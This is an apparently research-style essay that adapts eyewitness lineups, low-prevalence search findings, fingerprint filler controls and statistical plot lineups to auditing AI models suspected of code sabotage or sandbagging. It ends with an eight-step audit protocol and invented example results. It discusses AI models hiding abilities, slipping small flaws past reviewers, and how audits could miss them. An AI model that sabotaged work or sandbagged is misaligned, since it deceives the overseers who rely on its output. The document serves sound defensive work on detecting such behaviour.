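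The rules of the sandbagging game also barred the auditors from arguing from comparisons among the five models, so they could not treat the five as a lineup. They could compare each model with a weaker one they knew to be benign, which made each verdict closer to a showup with one reference photograph. We don't know whether a proper lineup would have reduced the false accusations.

Even the team that trained the benign models had trouble confirming that the models weren't hiding abilities, because nobody has a reliable way to tell whether a model has lost an ability or is hiding it. The rules therefore required each benign model to score no more than five percentage points below the model it came from. The team dropped one test for two of the benign models because training had lowered their scores on it by about ten points.

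### How many honest sets are enough?

Suppose reviewers judge *n* honest sets without accusing any version. Their true rate of false accusation, *f*, could still be above zero. A common way to set an upper limit is to find the rate at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *f*)*ⁿ* = 0.05.

If an auditor raises no false alarms in 60 honest sets, the 95% upper confidence limit on the false-alarm rate per set, *f*, is 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 4.9%. After only ten such sets, the limit is 26%. Getting it below 1% takes about 300 sets with no false alarms.

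Reviewers are unlikely to have a clean record if they resemble the one in the worked example, who accuses a version in 40% of honest sets. The number of sets needed to estimate a rate *r* to within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, is approximately

*n* = 1.96² × *r* × (1 − *r*) ÷ *m*².

For a rate near 40%, this gives about 92 sets for a margin of ten percentage points and about 370 for a margin of five.

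In the example, reviewers falsely accuse the suspected model only about 6.6% of the time. To measure that rate directly, by counting only accusations against one designated version, an auditor would need about 850 sets to estimate it to within 1.7 points. Counting all accusations and dividing by six, as Wixted and Mickes did for the laboratory lineups, gives the same precision with 92 sets. This shortcut works only if the suspected model's version doesn't stand out, which auditors can check with mock reviewers.

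These calculations also assume that the answers are independent. The result may not apply to other reviewers if one person judges all 92 sets, and it may depend on one odd but honest version if 92 people judge the same set. An organisation should therefore use many reviewers and many sets.

### What an accusation is worth when sabotage is rare

Control trials measure how often reviewers accuse honest sets, but the chance that a flagged set contains sabotage also depends on the base rate, the share of all sets that contain sabotage. As calculated earlier, the reviewer with a criterion of 1.4 accuses a version in 82% of sets with sabotage and 40% of honest sets. If half of all sets contain sabotage, then 67% of the sets she flags contain it (0.82 ÷ (0.82 + 0.40)).

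Now suppose that only one set in a hundred contains sabotage, and she judges 10,000 sets. She flags 82 of the 100 sabotaged sets, but also 3,960 of the 9,900 honest ones. Only 2% of the sets she flags contain sabotage, although she is as skilled and as strict as before.

| Share of sets with sabotage | Flagged sets that contain sabotage | Accusations of the suspected version that are right | Sets answered "none" that contain sabotage |
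|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 67% | 91% | 23% |
| 1 in 10 | 19% | 53% | 3% |
| 1 in 100 | 2% | 9% | 0.3% |

Accusations against the suspected model's version are more likely to be right because most false accusations fall on the checked versions, where the auditors can recognise them as false. Even so, only 9% are right when the base rate of sabotage is one in a hundred. Raising the criterion to 2.5 would make about a third of them right, but the reviewer would fail to name seven in ten sabotaged versions.

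A second reviewer might help. If two such reviewers both accused the suspected version, and their mistakes were independent, they would be right about half the time at a base rate of one in a hundred. But Kamitani and Shirakawa warn that pieces of evidence with a shared weakness add less than the same number of independent pieces would. For example, both reviewers may accuse an honest version because it handles expired links clumsily.

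A reviewer whose accusations are right only 2% of the time may still be useful. The engineers would have to investigate about 49 false alarms for each set that contained sabotage, which might be worthwhile if a test could settle each accusation in minutes. But such an accusation would be a poor basis for punishing anyone or declaring a model deceptive.

### How many Houston suspects were guilty?

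An organisation that doesn't know how often its models sabotage code can't tell which row of the table applies to it. Police don't know what share of their suspects are guilty either, but researchers have estimated it for Houston using only witnesses' answers.

The counts in Wixted and Mickes show roughly how this is possible. Houston witnesses picked fillers 104 times and suspects 114 times. At a rate of one innocent suspect for every five fillers, at most about 21 of the suspect picks would be of innocent people, which suggests about 93 correct identifications. But those 93 could have come from 100 guilty suspects whom nearly every witness recognised, or from 200 whom only half the witnesses recognised.

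The witnesses' confidence helps decide between these possibilities. In the simultaneous lineups, witnesses were highly confident in 49 of their 68 suspect picks but only 9 of their 48 filler picks. This suggests that many witnesses remembered the culprit well, in which case they would have recognised most of the guilty suspects. The researchers fitted the strongest-option model to all the answers to estimate d′, the criteria and the base rate. At the fitted values, witnesses would pick about 91% of guilty suspects from a simultaneous lineup. The estimated base rate was 35%, which means about two-thirds of the suspects were innocent. When the researchers fixed the rate at 50%, the model fitted significantly worse.

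Wixted and Mickes tested the method on the laboratory data without using the labels for guilt. The model estimated that the culprit was present in 45% of the simultaneous lineups (the true figure was 50%) and 60% of the sequential ones (the true figure was 61%). When the researchers changed the mix so that 35% of the lineups contained the culprit, the estimates were 32% and 37%.

The Psychonomic Society's *Psychological science can now tell us how many innocent suspects are in police lineups* describes a broader test by Cohen and colleagues in 2020. They pooled 10,137 decisions from 13 experiments and drew 5,000 samples with base rates from 20% to 80%. The estimates were close to the true rates, though slightly too high at 20% and slightly too low at 80%. The method failed when the suspect stood out, because the extra picks of innocent suspects raised the model's estimate of guilt.

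Possible bias in the lineups is the main reason to doubt the Houston figure. Wixted and Mickes' extended model, which allows for this bias, also gave 35%. In simulations of biased lineups, the extended model estimated 46% when the true figure was 50%, and 31% when it was 35%. But the researchers generated those data from the same model, with at least 100,000 decisions in each test. Houston had only 348 witnesses, and their lineups may have been unfair in ways the model doesn't represent.

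An organisation could make a simpler estimate with the error rates from its control trials. If reviewers flag a share *P* of sets with sabotage, a share *A* of honest sets and a share *F* of live sets, then

base rate = (*F* − *A*) ÷ (*P* − *A*).

If *P* is 82%, *A* is 40% and *F* is 42%, the estimated base rate is about 5%. But the estimate would be 15% if *A* were 35%, and zero if *A* were 42%. Ninety-two honest sets are too few to distinguish between these values of *A*. The method could show that sabotage was common, but it can't measure a rate of one in a hundred without thousands of control trials. It also assumes that live sabotage is as easy to find as the sabotage used to measure *P*.

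### Why people miss rare targets

If sabotage is rare, reviewers may also become worse at catching it. Psychologists call a similar problem in visual search, where people look for a target among other objects, the low-prevalence effect. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025), Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

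Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's breast-screening service, spread over nine months so that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later reviewed the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher share of the cancers in the clinic than in that session.

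Most of the effect seems to come from a stricter criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required more evidence before reporting one, and the average shift was large (1.8 standard deviations on the scale used to compare studies). Their ability to tell targets from other objects did not change reliably. The true shift may be smaller, because larger studies found smaller shifts, which can happen when small studies with weak results go unpublished. The analysis also left out more than half of the qualifying comparisons for lack of data.

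A stricter criterion can be reasonable when sabotage is rare. If the reviewer in the worked example raises her criterion from 1.4 to 2.0, she accuses a version in 13% of honest sets instead of 40%, but she names the sabotaged version in only 48% of sabotaged sets instead of 66%. If one set in a hundred is sabotaged, she makes about 150 fewer false accusations for each additional sabotaged version she fails to name. Whether the stricter criterion is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. It would be worse if a single flaw could expose every customer's account.

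In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, people became stricter still when they learned after each answer whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that nothing was there. Without feedback, people may become less strict. In some experiments where people sorted images or other items into categories, they began to include more doubtful cases in a category as its clear examples became rarer. Reviewers of live code seldom learn whether their verdicts were right, so they might also become less strict as sabotage becomes rarer. An organisation would have to measure this rather than assume that its reviewers behave like radiologists.

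Attention may matter as well as strictness. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches in which 10% or 50% of displays contained a target. They attribute most of the misses to drifting attention, as their title indicates (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). If they are right, telling a bored reviewer to be less strict will not help much. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* may have had a similar lapse after a task in which the code was correct.

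### Planting targets

One remedy is to add targets whose location the organiser knows. Airports in many countries do this with threat image projection, which inserts a fake gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the screen immediately shows that it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must get more training.

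*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Catchpole and colleagues in which airports that adopted the system detected more threats than those that had not. Screeners also found the work more engaging. Outsiders can't easily check how well the system works, because its performance data are classified.

Becker and colleagues tested the idea on students who searched for a letter T among shapes like the letter L. In the first experiment, 102 students each judged 250 displays, of which 10% contained a T. In another block, half of the students also saw 50 extra displays scattered among the ordinary ones. Every extra display contained a T, which the program circled after the student had answered. With the extra displays, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays and did not make more false reports. The other students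 saw 50 extra displays in a single run, half of them with a T, and this worked about as well.

The benefit depended on which letter the experimenters planted. In the second experiment, students searched for either a T or an O. When every planted target was a T, they found more of the ordinary Ts but no more of the ordinary Os, and vice versa. In an eye-tracking experiment, students looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted more often and did not examine more shapes overall, which suggests why the benefit was limited to that letter.

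A fourth experiment compared planted targets with and without feedback. With the two groups combined, detection of the frequently planted letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, and feedback did not significantly change the size of the gain. Becker and colleagues conclude that planted targets work mainly by making that type of target seem more common. They still recommend feedback so that people learn about the targets they missed.

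Other evidence is less favourable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies and that the only one that worked, periods of frequent targets with feedback, also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues found no such increase, but their students made almost no false reports, so the task was poorly suited to detecting an increase. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) reports that inserting catch trials (planted cases) does not improve sensitivity over double screening. Planted cases might still help a radiologist who works alone, but a second reader appears to do at least as well.

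The result about unplanted letters is the most worrying one for code review. Reviewers who repeatedly see planted reset links that work twice may get better at finding that flaw but no better at noticing code that sends passwords to a stranger. An organisation should therefore plant many kinds of sabotage, but it can plant only the kinds someone has thought of. Becker and colleagues suggest that varied examples might help people find other members of a broad category such as weapons, though they did not test this. Engineers would also have to keep planted flaws off the live website.

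Planting also takes a lot of material. In the first experiment, the scattered extra displays raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. If one live set in a hundred contains sabotage, auditors would need to add 100 sets with planted sabotage for every 1,000 live sets to raise the share to one in ten.

### Choosing the mix and describing it

Adding honest control sets makes sabotage rarer, so reviewers expect it less, while planting sabotage has the opposite effect. An organisation therefore has to decide how many of each it needs for measurement and what mix it wants reviewers to see.

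The precision of the measured error rates depends on the number of control sets, not their share of the work. An organisation that reviews 1,000 live sets a year could estimate both error rates to within about ten percentage points by adding 100 verified honest sets and 100 with planted sabotage. If ten of the live sets contained sabotage, reviewers would encounter it in about 9% of all their sets. The organisation would still have to use the live base rate of 1% to work out how likely an accusation in a live set was to be correct.

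An organisation that was certain sabotage was rare could do without most of the honest controls. If one live set in a hundred contained sabotage, reviewers with the error rates above would flag 40.4% of live sets and 40% of honest ones, so the live rate would be a good estimate of the false-alarm rate. But an organisation usually audits a model because it doesn't know how often the model sabotages its work. If reviewers flagged 60% of live sets, the organisation would need verified honest sets to tell whether the model was dishonest or the reviewers were too suspicious.

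The control sets should look like ordinary work and be mixed in with it, as the extra mammograms were in the hospital. A separate test in which half the sets are honest is easier to organise, and may be the only option for a team that judges a few dozen sets a year. But the low-prevalence effect suggests that reviewers would miss more sabotage in their daily work, where it is rarer, than in the test.

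Reviewers should know that control trials exist. The organiser can truthfully tell them that some sets contain planted sabotage, others are entirely honest, and the two kinds are mixed at random. The organiser should not promise a fixed number, such as one sabotaged set in every ten, because a reviewer who found it would relax for the rest. The experiment by Kucina and colleagues gives some support for leaving the number vague, since blank lineups worked when witnesses expected a series of lineups and failed when they expected exactly two.

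Telling reviewers the true base rate could help them judge more sensibly how much evidence to require, but it might also make them require too much. In live work, the organiser seldom knows the true rate anyway. Exaggerating it would probably increase false accusations, and experienced reviewers would eventually stop believing the organiser. If reviewers are missing too much, planting more sabotage would be more honest than exaggerating, because the higher rate would be real.

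Reviewers also learn from feedback how common all-honest trials are. Immediate feedback on planted sabotage gives them a chance to learn from a miss. Immediately confirming every correct "none" could make them less willing to accuse, so the organiser might report those results in a monthly summary instead. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable shift from feedback given in summaries, but all their evidence on summaries came from one publication. The organiser should probably correct false accusations promptly too, because reviewers who learn only about their misses have a reason to accuse more often.

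## Did lineups work when other fields adopted them?

Researchers have tested lineups on fingerprint examiners, and statisticians use them to check graphs. Both groups compare evidence that is in front of them, as code reviewers do, so their results may apply to audits better than results from eyewitnesses do. In the fingerprint experiments, fillers protected innocent suspects but made answers that cleared a suspect less reliable. Statistical lineups can reveal patterns that nobody thought to test for, but when a suitable ordinary test exists, it usually detects more.

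### Fingerprints among fillers

A fingerprint examiner normally compares a print from the crime scene with one print from the suspect. Like a showup, this gives the examiner only one person to accuse. In 2013, Gary Wells and others proposed the filler-control method, also known as an evidence lineup. The examiner compares the crime-scene print with the suspect's print and with fillers, prints from people who are known not to have left it. She doesn't know which print is the suspect's. Supporters expected three benefits:

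- Information about the case should have less influence. An examiner who hears that the suspect has confessed may see more similarity between the prints, or accept a weaker match. If she can't tell which print is his, the confession gives her no reason to favour it.
- Some mistakes should come to light immediately. Every match to a filler is an error, so a laboratory can estimate error rates for a technique or for an individual examiner.
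- Examiners should become less overconfident as they learn about these errors.

Overconfident testimony can contribute to wrongful convictions. Two examiners testified that bite marks on a murder victim matched Ray Krone's teeth, and one called it a "definite match". Krone was sentenced to death and spent more than ten years in prison before DNA proved his innocence.

*Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* (2025) describes the first experiments on the third benefit. In Experiment 1, 347 students watched a short training video, then judged eight crime-scene prints. Half compared each one with a single suspect's print, and the others compared it with four prints, the suspect's and three fillers that a fingerprint database had listed as close but wrong matches. The suspect had left the crime-scene print in four of the eight cases. Students who picked a filler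 learned immediately that it came from an innocent person. Experiment 2 repeated the test with 105 forensic science students, only two of whom had worked as fingerprint examiners.

| | Exp. 1, suspect only | Exp. 1, with fillers | Exp. 2, suspect only | Exp. 2, with fillers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty suspect: matched the suspect | 67.7% | 38.5% | 66.5% | 44.9% |
| Guilty suspect: matched a filler | – | 40.8% | – | 35.2% |
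| Guilty suspect: "no match" | 32.3% | 20.7% | 33.5% | 19.9% |
| Innocent suspect: matched the suspect | 35.7% | 13.2% | 29.9% | 9.7% |
| Innocent suspect: matched a filler | – | 60.1% | – | 53.1% |
| Innocent suspect: "no match" | 64.3% | 26.7% | 70.1% | 37.2% |

Because half of the suspects were guilty, the table also shows how often each answer was right. In Experiment 1, fillers raised the accuracy of matches to the suspect from 65% to 74%, but lowered the accuracy of "no match" from 67% to 56%. In Experiment 2, the accuracy of matches to the suspect rose from 69% to 82%, and the accuracy of "no match" fell from 68% to 65%. When students picked a filler, the suspect was innocent only about 60% of the time, so a filler pick was weak evidence of innocence.

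The gain for innocent suspects may partly reflect which prints the researchers chose. When the suspect was innocent, students in Experiment 1 matched one of the four prints 73.3% of the time. If the suspect's print had looked no better or worse a match than the fillers, students would have picked it in a quarter of those cases, or 18.3% of the time overall, instead of 13.2%. Matches to the suspect would then have been right 68% of the time, barely more than without fillers. The same adjustment to Experiment 2 leaves a gain of about five percentage points.

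Students might also have protected innocent suspects without fillers by being stricter. Students in Experiment 1 who saw only the suspect's print had a d′ of about 0.83, calculated with the formula for options judged one at a time. If they had raised their criterion until they falsely matched 13.2% of innocent suspects, they would have correctly matched 39% of guilty ones, almost exactly the result with fillers. In Experiment 2, students with fillers correctly matched 45% of guilty suspects, compared with the 36% this calculation predicts without fillers, but the difference could be due to chance. The researchers found no reliable difference in either experiment in how well matches to the suspect separated the guilty from the innocent.

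More reliable accusations may be worth missing some deception when an auditor is deciding whether to punish a model's developer or withdraw a product. Someone who mainly wants to know whether a piece of code is safe to use has less reason to add fillers, because fillers may make the answer "none" less informative.

### Feedback that didn't reduce overconfidence

The students who used fillers were more overconfident, contrary to the researchers' prediction. When they declared a match, their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 28 percentage points in both experiments. Without fillers, confidence roughly matched accuracy in Experiment 1 and was five points below it in Experiment 2.

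When the suspect was innocent, this measure counts every match as wrong, including matches to fillers. By this measure, fillers cut the accuracy of matches in Experiment 1 from 65% to 34%, while average confidence fell only from about 66% to 62%. The researchers attribute this gap between accuracy and confidence to the hard-easy effect, people's tendency to become more overconfident as a task gets harder. Comparing four similar prints is harder than comparing one, and the students didn't lower their confidence enough to reflect that.

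They picked a filler about half the time and received a correction each time, yet the relationship between their confidence and accuracy did not improve over the eight cases. Professionals might learn more from years of corrections, but telling audit reviewers when they pick a filler may not be enough to make their confidence reliable.

Confidence was still useful for matches to the suspect, the accusations that could harm someone. In Experiment 1, 93% of suspect matches made with at least 91% confidence were correct with fillers, compared with 75% without them. In Experiment 2, the figures were 92% and 67%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The innocent suspects' less suspicious-looking prints may have helped here too.

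Confidence in a filler pick or in "no match" is harder to interpret. An examiner who says she is 90% sure that a filler matches reveals little about the suspect's print. The researchers suggest asking examiners to rate each print separately. A code reviewer could likewise rate all six versions, so that even if she picked a filler, the auditor would still learn something about the suspected version.

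### Experienced examiners and misleading information

Professionals were more cautious with fillers than the students were. *The impact of evidence lineups on fingerprint expert decisions* (Kukucka and colleagues, 2020) tested 43 experienced fingerprint examiners, who could call the evidence inconclusive. With fillers, they made fewer correct identifications and gave more inconclusive answers. Errors were rare, but fillers occasionally exposed one that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

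The students had no inconclusive option, so some of their filler picks might otherwise have been inconclusive answers. Allowing an "unsure" answer could also reduce false accusations in an audit, but the auditors would have to decide who examines the uncertain cases. Professionals rarely make errors, so a laboratory would need many cases to distinguish an examiner who picks a filler once in 200 cases from one who does so once in 100.

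The evidence on whether fillers reduce the influence of case information is more favourable. Quigley-McBride and Wells tested this idea in *Filler Samples Neutralize Contextual Bias in Forensic Examination*, a 2017 conference presentation, and published a full study in 2018. They reported that fingerprint lineups neutralised the effect of case information on novices. *Practical Solutions to Forensic Contextual Bias* describes a successful replication. In both of its experiments, fillers reduced the effect of suggestive information and protected innocent suspects from mistaken matches.

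Fillers may not remove a fingerprint examiner's suspicion. If she has heard about a confession, she may declare a match more readily, but her mistakes can then fall on any of the prints. Similarly, if an organiser mentions that a model failed an honesty test last month, a reviewer may flag more code, but she can't direct her suspicion at that model's version unless she can recognise it.

In the replication's second experiment, using fillers only for verification, when an examiner checks an earlier decision, also reduced incorrect matches. An organisation might similarly save effort by having one reviewer read the suspected code alone and adding honest versions for comparison only if she accused it. A second reviewer would then test the accusation without knowing which version the first had accused. This would not help catch sabotage that the first reviewer missed.

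In 2023, Guyll and Madon proposed another method, which keeps fillers out of the comparison. A go-between would give the examiner two separate pairs of prints, one from the case and one mock pair whose answer the laboratory knows. The examiner would judge each pair without knowing which is real, so she would still face a hidden test, but without the added difficulty of comparing four prints at once. Nobody had tested the method when the 2025 experiments appeared. In an audit, a reviewer could judge the suspected file and a control file separately, each against its own specification, with sabotage planted in some of the control files.

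### A real graph among simulated ones

Statisticians adopted the lineup for a different problem. People easily see patterns in random data, and a statistician who notices a curve or cluster on a graph may not know whether it means anything. Buja, Cook and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical inference for exploratory data analysis and model diagnostics*, proposed hiding the real graph among graphs of simulated data, which they called null plots. One of their examples asks whether American cities with milder climates have more expensive housing:

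1. The statistician assumes for the sake of the test that climate and housing costs are unrelated. This is the null hypothesis.
2. A computer shuffles the housing costs among the cities 19 times. This breaks any link with climate but leaves the costs themselves unchanged.
3. It plots the 19 shuffled data sets and puts the real plot in a random position among them.
4. Someone who hasn't seen the real plot picks the one that looks most different.

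If the null hypothesis is true, the real plot is another shuffle, and the viewer has a one-in-20 chance of picking it. Picking it therefore gives a p-value of 0.05. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this striking if the null hypothesis is true. The viewer doesn't have to explain the choice, but an explanation helps the statistician identify the pattern.

A pattern may show up only when there is enough data. Buja and colleagues give the example of daily returns on HSBC shares. The returns for 2005 alone look much like the same returns in shuffled order, because the year was calm. The returns from 1998 to 2005 should stand out from shuffled versions, because large price movements clustered around crises. A reviewer might likewise be unable to recognise sandbagging from one program but notice it across many.

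The procedure works only if the viewer has not seen the real plot before, since a familiar plot may stand out even if it contains no pattern. Auditors therefore have a reason not to show a reviewer the suspected version twice, even though she isn't relying on memory. Similarly, *Colour Blinded by the Noise* (2026) notes that if a designer gives the target data their own colour, a lineup can no longer test whether the data stand out naturally.

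Statisticians have an advantage over auditors because null plots are generated without a real pattern. Nobody has to check 19 shuffled data sets for hidden patterns the way engineers have to check honest code for bugs. Even so, *Trust Your Gut* (2024) notes that lineups can be hard to use in practice because realistic null data are hard to create. The problem is worse for code because an auditor can't simulate what the suspected model would have written if it had been honest, whereas a statistician can often simulate data without the pattern.

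This difference limits what auditors can conclude from a small p-value. If reviewers often pick the suspected model's version from a set, they can distinguish it from the others, but they may be responding to sabotage or to an unusual way of naming variables. To infer sabotage, auditors also need to find the flaw itself or compare the version with closely matched honest ones.

### Why 12 picks out of 72 gave a p-value of 0.0077

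A single viewer can't produce a p-value below 0.05 from 20 plots. In a set of six versions of code, the limit is one in six, or about 0.17. Statisticians therefore combine the answers of several viewers. If *K* viewers choose independently from *m* plots, and *k* of them pick the real one, then

p = P(*X* ≥ *k*), where *X* follows a binomial distribution with *K* trials and probability 1/*m*.

Buja and colleagues print the inequality the other way round, but this must be a slip, because they also say that *p* is 0.05^*K* when every viewer picks the real plot.

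In *Human Factors Influencing Visual Statistical Inference*, Majumder, Hofmann and Cook (2014) used a lineup to test the null hypothesis that the 2012 American presidential election results were consistent with the final state polls. They simulated 19 elections from the polls and their margins of error, drew each one as a pair of towers of electoral votes, and hid the real result among them. Of 72 viewers, 12 picked the real election, compared with the 3.6 expected from guessing. The binomial formula gives a p-value of about 0.0002, but Majumder and colleagues report 0.0077, more than 30 times as large.

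The binomial figure is too small because all 72 people saw the same 20 plots. If one plot happens to be eye-catching, many viewers will pick it for the same reason. In the extreme case, everyone has identical taste and chooses the same plot. If there is no real pattern, that plot still has a one in 20 chance of being the real one. All 72 viewers picking the real plot would then be no stronger evidence than one viewer picking it, although it would count as overwhelming evidence under the binomial formula.

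Simulation can account for some plots attracting more picks than others. *P-value calculations*, a piece of published statistical code, gives each plot a random level of attractiveness. Each simulated viewer then picks a plot, with more attractive plots more likely to be picked. The program repeats this thousands of times and counts how often the real plot receives at least as many picks as it did in the experiment.

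VanderPlas, Röttger and colleagues, in *Statistical significance calculations for scenarios in visual inference*, have since proposed a formula with a parameter, α, for how evenly the null plots attract viewers:

p = sum over *x* from *k* to *K* of C(*K*, *x*) × B(*x* + α, *K* − *x* + (*m* − 1)α) ÷ B(α, (*m* − 1)α).

Here C(*K*, *x*) is the number of ways to choose *x* viewers from *K*, and B is the beta function. When α is low, a few plots attract most of the picks. As α rises, viewers spread their picks more evenly and the result approaches the binomial one. For 12 picks out of 72, the formula gives about 0.049 if α is 1 and 0.013 if α is 3, so the same votes can be borderline or strong evidence depending on how much viewers' picks cluster.

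Small changes in the number of picks also matter. In *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (2015), 11 of 73 viewers picked the real plot, for a p-value of 0.0171. The election lineup had just one more pick and one fewer viewer, but its p-value was less than half as large.

Suppose ten code reviewers each choose the most suspicious of six versions, and five choose the suspected model's. The binomial formula gives a p-value of 0.015, but if α is 1, the corrected value is 0.084. Giving every reviewer different honest versions would weaken the dependence between their choices but not remove it, because the suspected version may have a harmless oddity that everyone notices. The calculation also assumes that every reviewer has to choose a version. In a later experiment with graphs, researchers let people pick none of the 20 plots and counted that answer as 1/20 of a pick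 for each plot. In an audit, this would hide the difference between a reviewer who can't decide and one who thinks all the versions are sound, so auditors should also report the "none" answers separately.

### Looking at graphs with nothing in them

Buja and colleagues proposed a second procedure, the Rorschach protocol, named after the inkblot test. Viewers see null plots and report any patterns they find. All of these discoveries are false, so their frequency shows how prone each viewer is to over-interpreting graphs. An analyst can also use the protocol before seeing the real plot, to get used to how random data look.

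Viewers who knew that every plot was null might stop looking carefully, so the organiser of a formal test leaves them unsure whether the real plot is included. A computer can include the real plot with a known probability and in a random position, so that the organiser doesn't know either. *The Rorschach protocol*, a published program, lets users set this probability.

The protocol resembles a blank police lineup, but statisticians also use it to learn which features mislead people. Auditors could do the same with all-honest sets by recording why reviewers made each accusation. If reviewers keep accusing honest versions because of an unusual software library, the organiser could explain why programmers use it.

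Null plots also help to estimate α. For *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (2024), Li, Cook and colleagues estimated it from 720 judgements of 36 lineups without a real pattern. Changing the estimate by up to 50% in either direction altered only a small percentage of their conclusions, according to the paper's appendix. An organisation could estimate α for its reviewers in the same way, by having several people judge each all-honest set.

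In three of Majumder and colleagues' experiments, each participant judged ten lineups. Participants became faster with practice, but only one of the experiments gave any sign that they became more accurate, and the improvement was minimal. Individuals differed considerably in skill, but age, sex and education explained little of the difference. At average difficulty, a graduate degree raised the chance of finding the real plot by only about four percentage points. The difficulty of the lineup mattered far more. If an auditor tests reviewers on a single planted flaw, the results may therefore reflect the difficulty of that flaw more than the reviewers' skill.

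### When people beat a statistical test

Li and colleagues compared viewers with ordinary statistical tests at checking a line fitted to data. Statisticians commonly do this by plotting the residuals, the distances between the data points and the line. A curve in this plot means a straight line was the wrong choice, and an uneven spread means the line predicts some cases less precisely than others. The researchers simulated data with one of these faults and hid its residual plot among 19 null plots. In total, 443 people made 7,974 judgements.

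In the main comparison, the standard test for curvature detected the fault in 69% of lineups, while viewers detected it in 32%. For uneven spread, the figures were 76% and 56%. Viewers found only one fault that the test had missed, in a plot with just 50 data points whose spread widened at both ends. Their picks gave a p-value of 0.026, while the test gave 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

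Li and colleagues argue that the ordinary tests are too sensitive, because they reject a statistical model for faults too small to affect its conclusions. But the researchers had put a real fault into every plot in the comparison, so the tests were right more often. The argument is reasonable for residual plots but less so for sabotage, because the size of a visible difference in code is a poor guide to the harm it can do. One missing line could let an attacker reuse every password-reset link, and a saboteur has good reason to keep the change small.

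Viewers were more useful when nobody knew which fault to look for. The tests for uneven spread and for skewed data were poor at detecting curvature, while viewers could look for any fault in a single lineup. Even the curvature test lost much of its power on a complicated curve at its recommended setting. A higher setting fixed this, but a statistician would have to know to use it. Li and colleagues also cite a 2013 study in which viewers did about as well as an ordinary test on clean data, and much better when contaminated data violated the test's assumptions. The researchers in that study saw no general need for a lineup where a suitable test exists.

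Auditors can divide work between software and people on the same principle. If the specification requires each reset link to work only once, a program should try every link twice, since a reviewer might miss the flaw. Reviewers can make better use of their time by looking for faults that no test covers. But the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* missed most of the flaws that passed the automatic checks, so auditors can't assume that people will find what the software misses.

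Software can also replace the viewers. *Automated Assessment of Residual Plots with Computer Vision Models* (2024) describes a program that estimates how far each plot departs from a good one. The p-value is then

p = (1 + number of null plots that score at least as high as the real one) ÷ *m*.

An AI reviewer that gave each version of the code a suspicion score could use the same formula. Since software doesn't get tired, it could compare the suspected version with 99 honest ones, lowering the smallest possible p-value from 0.17 to 0.01. But an organisation would need 99 honest versions of the same feature.

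## What would an audit protocol look like, and could a deceptive model defeat it?

The company with the password-reset feature could combine the lineup rules into an eight-step audit. In the table, support for a step is direct if someone has tested it on people auditing AI, and by analogy if the tests used witnesses or other kinds of judge. An untested step rests on reasoning alone.

| Step | Finding behind it | Support |
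|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down why the model is under suspicion | Accusations are less reliable when few suspects are guilty | by analogy |
| 2. Collect five honest versions, written independently to the same specification, and check them | Fair fillers usually reduce false identifications | by analogy; how much checking is enough is untested |
| 3. Ask people who lack the specification to pick out the model's version | Mock witnesses can spot a suspect who stands out | by analogy |
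| 4. Remove names and dates, and shuffle the versions for each reviewer | A face's position affects how often people guess it | by analogy |
| 5. Choose someone to run the session who doesn't know which version is the model's | Officers who know the suspect can steer a witness | by analogy |
| 6. Say that there may be no sabotage, and offer "none" as an answer | Witnesses who hear this pick fewer innocent people | by analogy |
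| 7. Record the reviewer's choice, the flaw she found and her confidence before any feedback | Feedback inflates witnesses' confidence | by analogy; asking for the flaw is untested |
| 8. Mix in all-honest sets and sets with planted sabotage | Benign models in the sandbagging game showed that the auditors suspected almost everything | direct for measuring errors; by analogy for keeping reviewers alert |

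The only direct support comes from one team of auditors judging whole models.

The evidence from witnesses for steps 5 to 7 is fairly strong. Wells and colleagues cite an experiment in which an administrator's smiles at one photograph led witnesses to pick it mistakenly. They also cite an analysis of six studies of culprit-absent lineups, in which 78% of witnesses picked someone after biased instructions, compared with 39% after unbiased ones. The Association for Psychological Science adds that administrators who know who the suspect is are more likely to treat a tentative remark as an identification when it is about the suspect than when it is about a filler. An auditor who reads "version four looks a bit odd" could make the same mistake, so the company should decide beforehand what counts as an accusation.

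Reviewers should also work separately. In another experiment that Wells and colleagues describe, 136 witnesses to a staged theft had all picked an innocent person from a lineup. Those who then heard that a fellow witness had picked the same person rated their confidence at 8.8 out of 10 on average. The average was 6.9 among those who heard nothing and 3.6 among those who heard that the other witness had rejected the lineup.

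### An audit of 200 sets

Suppose the company runs this protocol on 200 sets, each with six versions of the code for a different task. In 100 sets, all six versions are honest. Another 60 contain one version with planted sabotage. The remaining 40 are live sets, each with one unlabelled version from the doubtful model and five checked ones. Fifteen reviewers judge 40 sets each, so every set gets three verdicts. The results below are invented and assume reviewers about as good as the one in the earlier examples (d′ = 2, criterion 1.4).

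| Sets | Verdicts | Named the planted or live version | Named a checked version | Answered "none" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 all-honest | 300 | – | 119 | 181 |
| 60 with planted sabotage | 180 | 120 | 28 | 32 |
| 40 live | 120 | 15 | 38 | 67 |

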